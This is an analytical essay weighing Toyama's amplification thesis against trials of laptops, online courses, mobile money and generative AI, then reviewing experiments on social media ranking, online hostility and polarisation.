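Toyama's thesis that technology amplifies human forces would be in doubt if a device that people received without much training helped the weak more than the strong, or if it changed what people wanted. Toyama mentions research suggesting that cable television empowers rural women in India, which may be an example of technology changing what people want. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found that after cable reached a village, women there were less likely to say that it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to prefer sons. On his website, Toyama now says that technology amplifies human forces "for the most part".

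Another danger is that the thesis can explain any result. If a project fails, a defender of the thesis can say that the people involved lacked ability or motivation, and if it succeeds, that they had both. A fair test has to measure what people can do before they get the technology.

*Affirmative Action Engineering*, one of several Boston Review replies to Toyama's 2010 essay, objects that most technology projects fail even in Silicon Valley, and that the successes are what matter. Another credits technical progress with helping to cut absolute poverty from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. Much of that fall happened in China, which was also reforming its economy, so it is hard to tell how much technology contributed. But Toyama's thesis is about what happens when someone brings technology to people who lack other things, and trials are better evidence on that.

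### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child aimed to give cheap, sturdy laptops to children in poor countries, and more than forty countries took part. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, argued that children in the developing world needed the newest technology. In Peru, researchers could test the program properly because they chose at random which rural primary schools would get the laptops.

Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 318 schools after fifteen months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more at school and at home. There was no sign of better scores in maths or language.

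Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, followed 531 schools for ten years and found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university. This suggests that the problem was not just that teachers needed more time. There was some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools were slower to move up a grade. The children became better at using computers, but their cognitive skills did not improve.

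According to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), 296 of these schools were in the laptop group and 235 in the comparison group. Some comparison schools later received laptops too, reaching about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, so the study could miss a small late benefit but would be very unlikely to miss a very large one.

Most teachers in the laptop schools took a forty-hour course, but their digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in lessons. Toyama would expect this, since there was little good teaching for the laptops to amplify. But the results would fit equally well if a laptop full of e-books were a poor teaching tool in any school.

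An experiment in Delhi helps to separate the two explanations. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian held a lottery for free places at after-school centres, where software gave each child exercises at the child's own level. In four and a half months, the winners improved in maths by 0.37 standard deviations more than the losers, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. Weak and strong pupils gained about the same amount, which was a far bigger relative improvement for the weakest, who were learning almost nothing at school.

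Equal gains for everyone are the additive pattern, which we should not see if the amplification thesis is right. Toyama could answer that the centres also gave children extra hours and an assistant who taught small groups, so they supplied human capacity as well as software. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* likewise notes that the gains in other studies often came from structured programmes with guided learning. But Toyama doubts that better design can do much, and here the software's design seems to have mattered. A twelve-year-old who read like a seven-year-old would probably have learned very little from software that gave her exercises for twelve-year-olds.

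### Free courses from Harvard and MIT

Around 2012, universities began offering free online courses to anyone with an internet connection, and promoters said the courses would democratise education. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) examined who took 68 courses that Harvard and MIT ran between 2012 and 2014, matching the home addresses of 164,198 American participants to census data on their neighbourhoods.

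The typical participant lived in a neighbourhood with a median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. For participants aged 13 to 17, the gap was about $23,000. Among teenagers who signed up, the odds of earning a certificate were about 1.75 times as high if a parent had a bachelor's degree. If 10% of teenagers whose parents had no bachelor's degree earned a certificate, for example, about 16% of the others would.

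Because the courses were free, these figures fit two of Toyama's reasons, ability and motivation. Across all ages, though, people from richer neighbourhoods were much more likely to enrol but, once enrolled, only slightly more likely to earn a certificate. The study could not measure whether the courses widened the gap in what people knew. A wealthy graduate who took a course for pleasure may have gained less from it than the rare poor teenager who used one to get into university.

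Hansen and Reich mention the television programme *Sesame Street* as an exception. Early research suggested that better-off children watched it more and learned at least as much from it, but Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine later found that it had narrowed a gap in readiness for school. Its makers designed it for poor children in particular, and its puppets appealed to four-year-olds, who needed no self-discipline to watch it. Toyama argues that educational television suffers from small audiences because people choose entertainment, but *Sesame Street* avoided this problem by being entertaining.

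### Mobile money in Kenya

M-PESA began in Kenya in 2007. It lets people store money on a mobile phone and send it by text message, while local agents, often shopkeepers, take in and pay out cash. Toyama predicted in 2011 that phones would continue to favour the rich and powerful without large investments in people and institutions. Suri and Jack found much more encouraging results in their 2016 paper, *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*.

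Suri and Jack surveyed Kenyan households between 2008 and 2014 and compared those that gained many M-PESA agents within a kilometre of home with those that gained few. Households headed by women benefited most. Those that had gained six agents by 2010 consumed about 18.5% more per person in 2014 than those that had gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was about 9 percentage points lower. Scaling up the results, Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty, and had led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation.

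Nobody assigned the agents at random, so the comparison is less secure than the one in Peru. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *The Curious Case of M-Pesa's Miraculous Poverty Reduction Powers*, argue that the comparison gets the cause backwards, because agents set up where customers already had money. Suri and Jack had anticipated this objection and used only the growth in agents up to 2010, before competition made companies more strategic about where to place them. They found that this growth was unrelated to how much people had consumed in 2007. The pattern of gains also supports their case. If agents had followed wealth, households headed by men should have gained as much as those headed by women in the same places, but they gained much less and on one measure lost slightly.

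Other criticisms are harder to answer. More than a third of the households outside Nairobi had dropped out of the survey by 2014, though the main results held up when Suri and Jack corrected for this. Bateman and colleagues point out that the study left out debt. Kenyans can now borrow between $5 and $500 through their phones and gamble it straight away. Since the study measured consumption, a family spending borrowed money would look better off until it had to repay. New traders may also have taken customers from old ones, which would make the total gain smaller than the study's figures. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt the figure of 194,000, but they don't justify Bateman and colleagues' conclusion that M-PESA gradually makes poor communities poorer.

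Toyama could argue that M-PESA supports his view, since people already wanted to help their relatives and the service made it cheaper. CGAP's *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* also attributes much of the success to the 110,000 people who worked as agents. But to argue this, he would have to give up the prediction that people who already have more will gain more.

A bottleneck is a better model for this case. Suppose a trader's income equals the smaller of two numbers, her skill and her tools. If her skill is 8 and her tools are 2, she earns 2. A phone that raises her tools to 6 triples her income, but it adds nothing for an equally skilled man whose bank account already does the same job. In this model, technology most helps capable people who lack one thing, and does almost nothing for people whose skill is the bottleneck. M-PESA fits the first description and the laptops in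 Peru may fit the second. This is only a plausible reading, because MIT News reports that it remains unclear exactly why M-PESA raised consumption.

### Who gains from generative AI

Generative AI is a harder test of Toyama's view, because it can supply some of the skill its user lacks. In the first trials, all from 2023, weaker workers gained most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company, some of whom got an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14% on average, by about a third for the least skilled workers and hardly at all for the best. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and found that ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40%, improved the quality and narrowed the gap between good and bad writers. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and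 colleagues found that, with AI, management consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and the others by 17%.

The support centre's tool had learned from records of past conversations and seemed to pass on the habits of the best workers. This comes close to substituting for missing ability, which Toyama said technology could not do.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse. The researchers recruited 640 Kenyans running small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, and gave half of them an adviser on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The others got a standard business guide. The researchers had recorded everyone's revenue and profit beforehand, which made this a fair test of Toyama's thesis.

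The adviser had no clear effect on average. But businesses that had started in the weaker half did almost 10% worse because of it, while those in the stronger half did about 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, because a difference at least as large as the gain would turn up about 7% of the time if the adviser had no effect on the stronger businesses.

The researchers first thought that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* now says that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, while stronger ones picked advice that suited their business. The researchers arrived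 at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs further testing. The trial also lasted only a few months, and the typical owner was 26, held a college degree and had been in business for a year.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that the tools left different amounts of judgement to their users. A support worker can send a suggested reply unchanged and soon see whether the customer is satisfied. A shopkeeper has to decide which of five plausible suggestions to follow, carry it out and wait weeks to learn whether it was a mistake. One of the researchers, David Holtz, thinks some human coaching would help weaker owners choose.

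Later studies have also had mixed results. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, reported in 2025, secondary-school pupils used a chatbot after school for six weeks with guidance from teachers, and their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. Pupils at every level gained, but the gains were larger for those who started with better marks and for girls, who had been behind.

How people use a tool seems to matter as much as how able they are. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use unfamiliar software. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. A tool that narrows the gap in what people produce can therefore still widen the gap in what they know.

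Weaker workers do not benefit from a tool if employers stop hiring them. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to others since late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of the decline, and economists still disagree about how much.

An institution can also lack the knowledge to use AI well. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, visited an American emergency call centre that had begun to accept text messages in 55 languages, using translation software. The software handled only formal Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in its traditional script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The staff were helpful and well meaning, but nobody had given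 them data on the translations' accuracy, and a dispatcher who speaks only English cannot spot a bad translation. Court and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on what the buyers and users already know, which is very close to Toyama's thesis. They found these faults in a single visit with two native speakers, though they tested only two languages.

### Which problems suit which thesis

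Weinberg's approach works best when people agree on the goal and the device needs only one simple decision from them. It also helps if the device is what they lack, as with Kenyan women who could trade but had no safe and private way to manage money. The more a technology requires daily effort or good judgement, the more its effects will depend on the abilities people already have.

A device's success also depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat it. European law has required new cars to have electronic immobilisers since 1998, and Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that these cut car theft in the Netherlands by about 40%, even allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. American law had no such rule, and Hyundai and Kia left immobilisers out of many cheaper models. Thefts of those cars soared after videos in 2021 and 2022 showed how to start them with a USB cable. Elsewhere,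 thieves have learned to copy or relay the signals of keyless cars. Safer roads don't have this problem, because careless drivers aren't trying to crash.

Toyama's thesis is strongest when the harm is something users want. From the 1980s, ultrasound scans let Chinese parents learn the sex of a fetus, and many who wanted a son aborted girls. Yuyu Chen, Hongbin Li and Lingsheng Meng estimated that access to ultrasound explains 40% to 50% of the rise in the proportion of boys among Chinese newborns. Ultrasound gave parents a new way to act on a very old preference for sons. South Korea had a similar imbalance around 1990, with about 116 boys born for every 100 girls. By the late 2000s the ratio was close to normal again, although pregnant women were still having scans. The government's punishment of some doctors who revealed a baby's sex may have helped, but surveys also show that far fewer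 Koreans still insisted on having a son.

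## What digital networks were expected to do, and what experiments show

Ultrasound served a preference that many Chinese and Korean parents already had. Enthusiasts for communication networks have expected more than that from their technology, because they thought it would improve people's preferences. Their argument has four steps:

1. People fight, and put up with tyrants, mainly because they lack facts and do not know one another.
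2. Networks supply facts and put strangers in touch.
3. People who have facts and contact become wiser and kinder.
4. Networks therefore make societies freer and more peaceful.

About six billion people now use the internet, so the second step has come true on a scale few forecasters imagined. The first and third steps can now be checked against experience.

### From the telegraph to Tahrir Square

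In August 1858 Queen Victoria and President James Buchanan exchanged greetings over the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Buchanan hoped it would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship". That year the journalists Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that it was "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist" now that nations could exchange thoughts so easily. The cable failed within weeks, probably in part because an engineer applied far too high a voltage.

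Britain and the United States nearly went to war in 1861, before anyone had replaced the failed transatlantic telegraph cable. An American warship had stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. News took nearly two weeks to cross the ocean, and some historians think the delay helped keep the peace by giving both governments time to calm down.

John Perry Barlow, a former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996 to protest against an American law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. He told governments that the people of cyberspace would build a civilisation "more humane and fair than the world your governments have made before". He expected its rules to emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good, so he was counting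 on people to behave well. The next year the Supreme Court, part of the government whose authority he had rejected, struck down the law's main indecency rules.

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had already attacked this outlook in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They pointed out that American taxpayers had paid for the early internet, and they wanted governments to help shape what came next, as France had done with its Minitel terminals. They objected to ownership and inequality, and did not blame human nature.

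Mark Zuckerberg built a business on Barlow's hope, telling investors in 2012 that when people share more, they come to understand other people's lives better. By then the Arab Spring seemed to have proved that the internet could also bring political freedom. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive, ran a Facebook page in memory of a young Egyptian whom the police had beaten to death, and used it to call for the protest of 25 January 2011. President Mubarak resigned seventeen days later. Ghonim told CNN that anyone who wanted to liberate a society should just give it the internet.

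In Egypt the army seized power in 2013, and in Tunisia, where the uprisings began, an elected president took sweeping powers in 2021. Ghonim said in a 2015 talk that he had been wrong, and that the tool that united people against Mubarak had then helped to divide them by spreading rumours and hatred. His first view had some basis, since the page did help to start the protests. But the crowds kept growing after the government cut off the internet on 28 January, so the protesters did not depend on the internet for long.

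### The doubters

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, had rejected the argument in the 1980s in his essay "Mythinformation". He thought computer enthusiasts relied on a chain of doubtful assumptions: that people are short of information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information makes power more equal. He replied that if a shortage of information caused ignorance, well-stocked libraries would have cured it. He expected large organisations to gain most from computers because they were best able to use them, a view that anticipates Toyama's amplification thesis.

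Evgeny Morozov published *The Net Delusion* in January 2011, as the Tunisian uprising was succeeding. He argued that dictators could use the internet for surveillance and propaganda, and that most people would use it for entertainment. When Western journalists announced a "Twitter revolution" in Iran in 2009, very few Iranians were on Twitter. The authorities later posted photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify them.

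Morozov also drew on research into East Germany by Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not, because the signal was too weak. Many viewers watched it to relax. In surveys from the late 1980s, those who could watch it were more satisfied with the communist regime, probably because it made life there more bearable.

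Other forecasts are specific enough to score.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nicholas Negroponte, 1995: people will buy books and newspapers over the internet | Right |
| Clifford Stoll, 1995: no online database will replace the daily newspaper | Mostly wrong, since American weekday print circulation has fallen by about two-thirds |
| Negroponte, 1997: in twenty years, children used to the internet will not know what nationalism is | Wrong |
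| Bill Clinton, 2000: controlling the internet in China is like nailing jelly to a wall | Wrong |
| Robert McHenry, 2004: open editing will drag Wikipedia's articles down to mediocrity | Wrong for most well-read articles |

Stoll, an astronomer who had tracked down a hacker, was wrong about shops and newspapers but right about online conversation. In the same *Newsweek* article, he complained that online forums gave everyone a voice and that this produced noise, harassment and anonymous threats. Five famous forecasts are too few to prove a rule, but in these cases the optimists predicted well what people would do more cheaply and poorly how people themselves would change.

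### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the optimists' best example because strangers, most of them unpaid, have written more than seven million articles in English alone. McHenry, a former editor of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, had good reason to doubt it because anyone could insert a mistake or a lie. In 2005 *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 science articles from each encyclopedia. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, which disputed the method.

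Wikipedia's contributors are as biased as anyone else, but the site limits the damage. Anyone can easily undo a change, volunteers can lock a disputed page or block a vandal, and a claim without a published source may soon be removed. Everyone who looks up a subject sees the same page, so opponents have to settle on one text. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found in 2019 that politically mixed groups of editors tended to produce better articles than one-sided groups, though they argued more.

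The Croatian Wikipedia runs on the same software, but a small group of nationalist administrators controlled it for about a decade. They blocked editors who disagreed with them and slanted its articles on the Second World War, until the wider Wikipedia community intervened in 2020 and 2021. Rules that let volunteers police one another work only while enough volunteers are willing to do it honestly.

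### "A sunny view of human nature"

An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal, makes the fullest case for blaming human nature. It begins with riots in Sri Lanka in 2018. Facebook users had spread a rumour that Muslims were putting sterilising drugs in people's food, and a video seemed to show a shopkeeper admitting it, though he had misunderstood the question. Over several days mobs burned mosques, shops and homes, and a young journalist died in one of the homes.

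The essay's explanation is that technology companies had a "sunny view of human nature". Their founders thought people were well meaning but badly informed, so they expected more information and more contact to do good. In practice, people used search engines to confirm what they already believed and social networks to find others like themselves. Sociologists would call these "bonding" ties between similar people, whereas the founders had hoped for "bridging" ties between different ones. Authoritarian rulers, meanwhile, came to welcome a technology that led their subjects to carry listening devices and publish their private thoughts. The essay advises hoping that people will behave well but expecting them to behave badly.

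The essay also blames the feed, the endless stream of posts that software picks for each user, whereas people once had to seek out web pages themselves. According to the essay, designers treated people's desires as fixed and tried to measure and satisfy them, while their products were changing those desires. This is hard to reconcile with blaming human nature. If a feed can make people's desires worse, those desires depend partly on design, and a different design might make them better.

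Critics of Facebook and YouTube point to their business model. Both earn their money from advertisements, so they gain when people stay longer, and their software favours posts that it predicts will get reactions. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents that showed how the company had done this. At one stage a like added one point to a post's score, an angry-face reaction added five and a substantial comment added thirty.

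Suppose a thousand people see a holiday photograph and a thousand see a false rumour.

| | Likes (1 point) | Angry reactions (5 points) | Long comments (30 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 100 | 0 | 2 | 160 |
| False rumour | 40 | 60 | 20 | 940 |

The software would put the rumour far above the photograph. If Facebook had counted only likes, the same reactions would have put the photograph ahead by 100 to 40. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. According to *The Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

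### Who is hostile online

If human nature is the main cause of online abuse, people who are abusive online should be abusive elsewhere too. Many people believe that anonymity and distance make ordinary users abusive. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) tested this belief in eight studies with 8,434 participants.

Their first three studies were surveys in the United States and Denmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans rated the hostility of online political discussion at 0.57 and of face-to-face discussion at 0.38. Danes saw a wider gap, 0.65 against 0.34. But when people reported how often they themselves did things such as making offensive comments, the averages were about the same online and offline. A person's hostility offline explained between 64% and 79% of the variation in hostility online.

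These percentages show that mostly the same people are hostile online and offline. They do not measure the share of online hostility that character causes, because offline hostility would explain just as much of the variation if everyone became exactly twice as rude on logging in. The similar averages are better evidence that people do not change online, but they rely on self-reports, and someone who is ruder online may not notice it.

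The most hostile people tended to be those who would take great risks for wealth or rank, so the wish to stand above others seems to matter here too. This trait predicted hostility about equally well online and offline. People with little of the trait talked about politics less online than in person, which leaves hostile people with a larger share of the online conversation.

Online remarks also reach more people. Suppose five people in a group of a hundred each make one vicious political remark a week. If each makes it at a table with four others, the average member of the group hears one every five weeks. If each posts it where all the others can see it, the average member sees about five a week, which is twenty-five times as many, even though the number of remarks is the same. Bor and Petersen found some support for this explanation, since people saw a disproportionate amount of online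 hostility aimed at third parties.

*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended the surveys to 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who were hostile offline were also hostile online, but the amount of hostility varied widely. People in most of Western Europe encountered it less than once a month, while Turkish respondents reported two or three incidents. Hostility was about five percentage points lower in countries one standard deviation more democratic, and somewhat higher in countries with more unequal incomes.

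Universal human nature cannot explain this difference, and neither can the platforms alone, since people in Turkey and Western Europe use many of the same ones. The researchers suggest that undemocratic and unequal societies push more people to fight for status. Their data show only correlations, and the companies may also police some languages less carefully. Haugen's documents showed that Facebook spent 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation on the United States, where only a small minority of its users live.

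### Leaving Facebook

Surveys of this kind cannot show whether a network has changed anyone, so economists have paid people to leave one. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes two such trials. In the first, which involved about 2,900 Americans, some participants gave up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving Facebook brought supporters of the two parties closer on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person to the 54th percentile. It also reduced their dislike of each other by 0.06 standard deviations, but that could have been chance.

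The second trial was larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and paid the others $25 to stay away for one week. Leaving Facebook reduced dislike of the other party by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. It changed views on issues by less than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. People who left Facebook or Instagram participated less in politics, mostly because they signed fewer online petitions and posted less.

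People who left Facebook also did about 0.10 standard deviations worse at telling real news events from invented ones. They may have become slightly better at recognising false stories then circulating, such as a claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent. So Facebook seems to have spread both facts and falsehoods. It made people better informed about the news but did not make them like their opponents more.

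According to Allcott and colleagues, American partisans' dislike of each other has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Facebook cannot have started this growth, which began a quarter of a century before it existed. But even the reduction of 0.03 standard deviations, which might be due to chance, would undo about a year and a half of the growth, so an effect "close to zero" could still matter. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro also found that polarisation grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among older Americans, who used the internet least. Cable television and the parties themselves are more likely explanations for that period.

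Both trials removed individuals from a network that everyone else kept using, so they could not show what would happen if everyone left. Someone who leaves Facebook for five weeks still votes for politicians who write their messages for its users, and still talks to friends who read it.

Leaving Facebook can also make people less tolerant. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues paid users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave the site in July 2019, during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left thought worse of other ethnic groups than did those who stayed, at least where few people from those groups lived nearby. Facebook may have been one of the few ways to meet people from other groups there, which is the kind of contact the optimists had hoped for.

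### The 2020 feed experiments

Other researchers in the same project with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, changed what people saw on the platforms. *Science* and *Nature* published four of the resulting papers in July 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers detected no change in the users' political attitudes.

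In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed about 23,000 Facebook users around a third fewer posts from like-minded sources, and again found no measurable change in their opinions. These results count against the idea that ranking software keeps people's opinions from changing, since replacing it for three months did not shift them.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the findings added to the evidence that Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but described its independence as "by permission". Meta's staff knew the data and systems, so they influenced which questions the academics thought to ask.

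Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues made a more specific objection in *Science* in 2024. Facebook had introduced dozens of emergency changes to its ranking around the election, and for a while these sharply reduced the untrustworthy news in people's feeds. This does not make the comparison wrong, but the people who kept the ranked feed were seeing less untrustworthy news than usual.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

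For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They did not need the company's permission because X already let users choose between the two feeds.

About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed. As on Facebook, moving them to the chronological feed did not change their opinions. Switching the others from the chronological feed to the ranked one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican concerns such as immigration and crime first, and 7.4 points more likely to dislike Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Overall, their opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The ranking had no detectable effect on how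 much supporters of each party disliked the other.

The researchers compared the first hundred posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed, against 27% in the chronological feed, and conservative posts were about a fifth more common in the ranked feed. People whom the researchers moved to the ranked feed also began to follow conservative activists.

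This last finding may explain why switching the ranking off did so little. A chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts people follow, so the ranking's influence continues after it is switched off. If the same is true of Facebook, the 2020 experiment came too late to remove that influence, because its participants had already chosen their friends and pages with the software's help. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways that a survey does not measure, and only about 1,200 of them took part.

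Twitter's ranking already favoured right-leaning politics before Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, according to a study by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues that *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists among earlier research. The lean therefore did not begin with Musk, though his open support for the American right makes it natural to suspect that he tilted the feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the software promotes whatever engages people, which at that time happened to be more conservative content. He would expect it to push users left in a country where left-wing posts drew more reactions.

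### Pushing hostile posts down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one part of the feed. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X who all saw a fair amount of politics there. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which marked political posts that showed several signs of contempt for opponents or for democracy. These posts made up about a tenth of everything people saw.

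After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down the feed for some users and adding more of them for others. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that American partisans took about three years to cool by that much. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

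The changes in feeling were almost the same size in both groups, even though the extension pushed down about 85 posts a day for the average user in one group and added only about 11 a day in the other. A little extra hostility may have a large effect, or the estimates may be imprecise. The true gain in warmth could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers measured it only on the day after the experiment ended, so it may not have lasted.

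Still, the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is the strongest evidence that ranking affects how people feel about each other. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect, but they tested X's own ranked feed, which contains more activists, more entertainment, less news and only slightly more political content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to do harm. Their experiment shows what a platform could achieve by ranking differently, but it doesn't measure how much dislike X's existing ranking has caused.

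People wrote the hostile posts, but the company may not have to choose between profit and civility, because the researchers detected no effect on how long people stayed or how often they shared posts.

### Division without elaborate ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, studied what happens on a simple network without most of the mechanisms that critics blame. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each a language model playing a person from an American election survey. They gave each model the person's age, income, religion, party and hobbies. In each of 10,000 steps, one user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

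The users sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of the links between partisans joining members of the same party. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and the top tenth of posts received 90% of the reposts. Strongly partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the differences in follower counts.

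Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems may come from the basic design of social networks, in which people discover new accounts through what others repost. Feeds can quickly become one-sided this way, even if everyone has only a mild preference for their own side. Suppose that people share posts from their own side twice as readily as posts from the other side, and that someone's feed starts out evenly mixed. After one round of sharing by like-minded people, two-thirds of the posts come from their own side. After a second round, 80% do, and after a third, 89%.

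Half of each user's feed in the simulated network came from people the user did not follow, and the software ranked these posts in a way that favoured popular ones. When the researchers replaced them with the newest posts, the users were just as divided by party, but attention became much more equal. The most popular user's follower count fell from about 203 to 56. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a similar result from a different model, in which a chronological feed spread users' attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed.

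Larooij and Törnberg tried six reforms, and none solved all the problems. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced the share of links between users of the same party, but only to about 87%, and it concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing users more from the other party had little effect.

Experiments on the third step of the optimists' argument have had mixed results. In a study published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats did not move significantly. In a study published in 2021, Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from the other side. Reading them made people slightly less hostile to the other party but did not change their opinions. Contact with opponents may work better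 through news reports than through their politicians and activists.

The largest doubt about the simulation is whether its users behave like real people. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models have their own biases, and a model told to play a Republican may act more like a caricature than most real Republicans do. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes checking whether results like these hold when researchers change details of the set-up, such as how many posts each user sees or how much each remembers. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad pattern with two other language models, but those models were probably trained on much of the same online text.

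The simulation also cannot separate the effect of the network's design from that of human partiality, because the simulated users preferred their own side from the start and the design magnified that preference. Separating the two would require a second population of users who did not care about party. If they remained mixed, human partiality would be as necessary to the division as the repost button.

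### Dividing the blame

These results cannot be added up to give people, ranking and network structure a percentage each, because causes that multiply one another do not have separate shares. In the rumour example, 300 of the points came from multiplying sixty angry users by a weight of five, and no calculation can divide those points between the users and Facebook. An experiment can measure only how much an outcome changes when one cause changes and the others stay the same.

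The studies also measured different outcomes. Bor and Petersen found that hostile messages come mostly from people who are hostile anyway. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking of posts changed opinions a little. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less warmth towards opponents when they saw more contempt. All three findings can be right, since a few quarrelsome people could write the posts, the software could choose who sees them, and many more ordinary people could like their opponents less as a result.

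Averages can also miss the worst harm, because a riot needs only a few people. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook, and this difference largely disappeared during local internet failures and Facebook outages. The outages were not randomly assigned, but they affected whole communities, which trials that paid individuals to leave social media could not do. The result suggests that the violence depended on the network as well as on the attackers' hatred, which presumably persisted when the connection failed.

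The evidence therefore gives little support to the strong form of the fallibility thesis, which holds that human failings are the main cause and do not change. Hostility differs widely between countries, and ranking posts differently for a week can change how people feel about their opponents. The evidence gives even less support to the optimists' third step. Facebook users knew more news than people who had left it, but they were no kinder, and the people most eager to fight for status used the network to do so.

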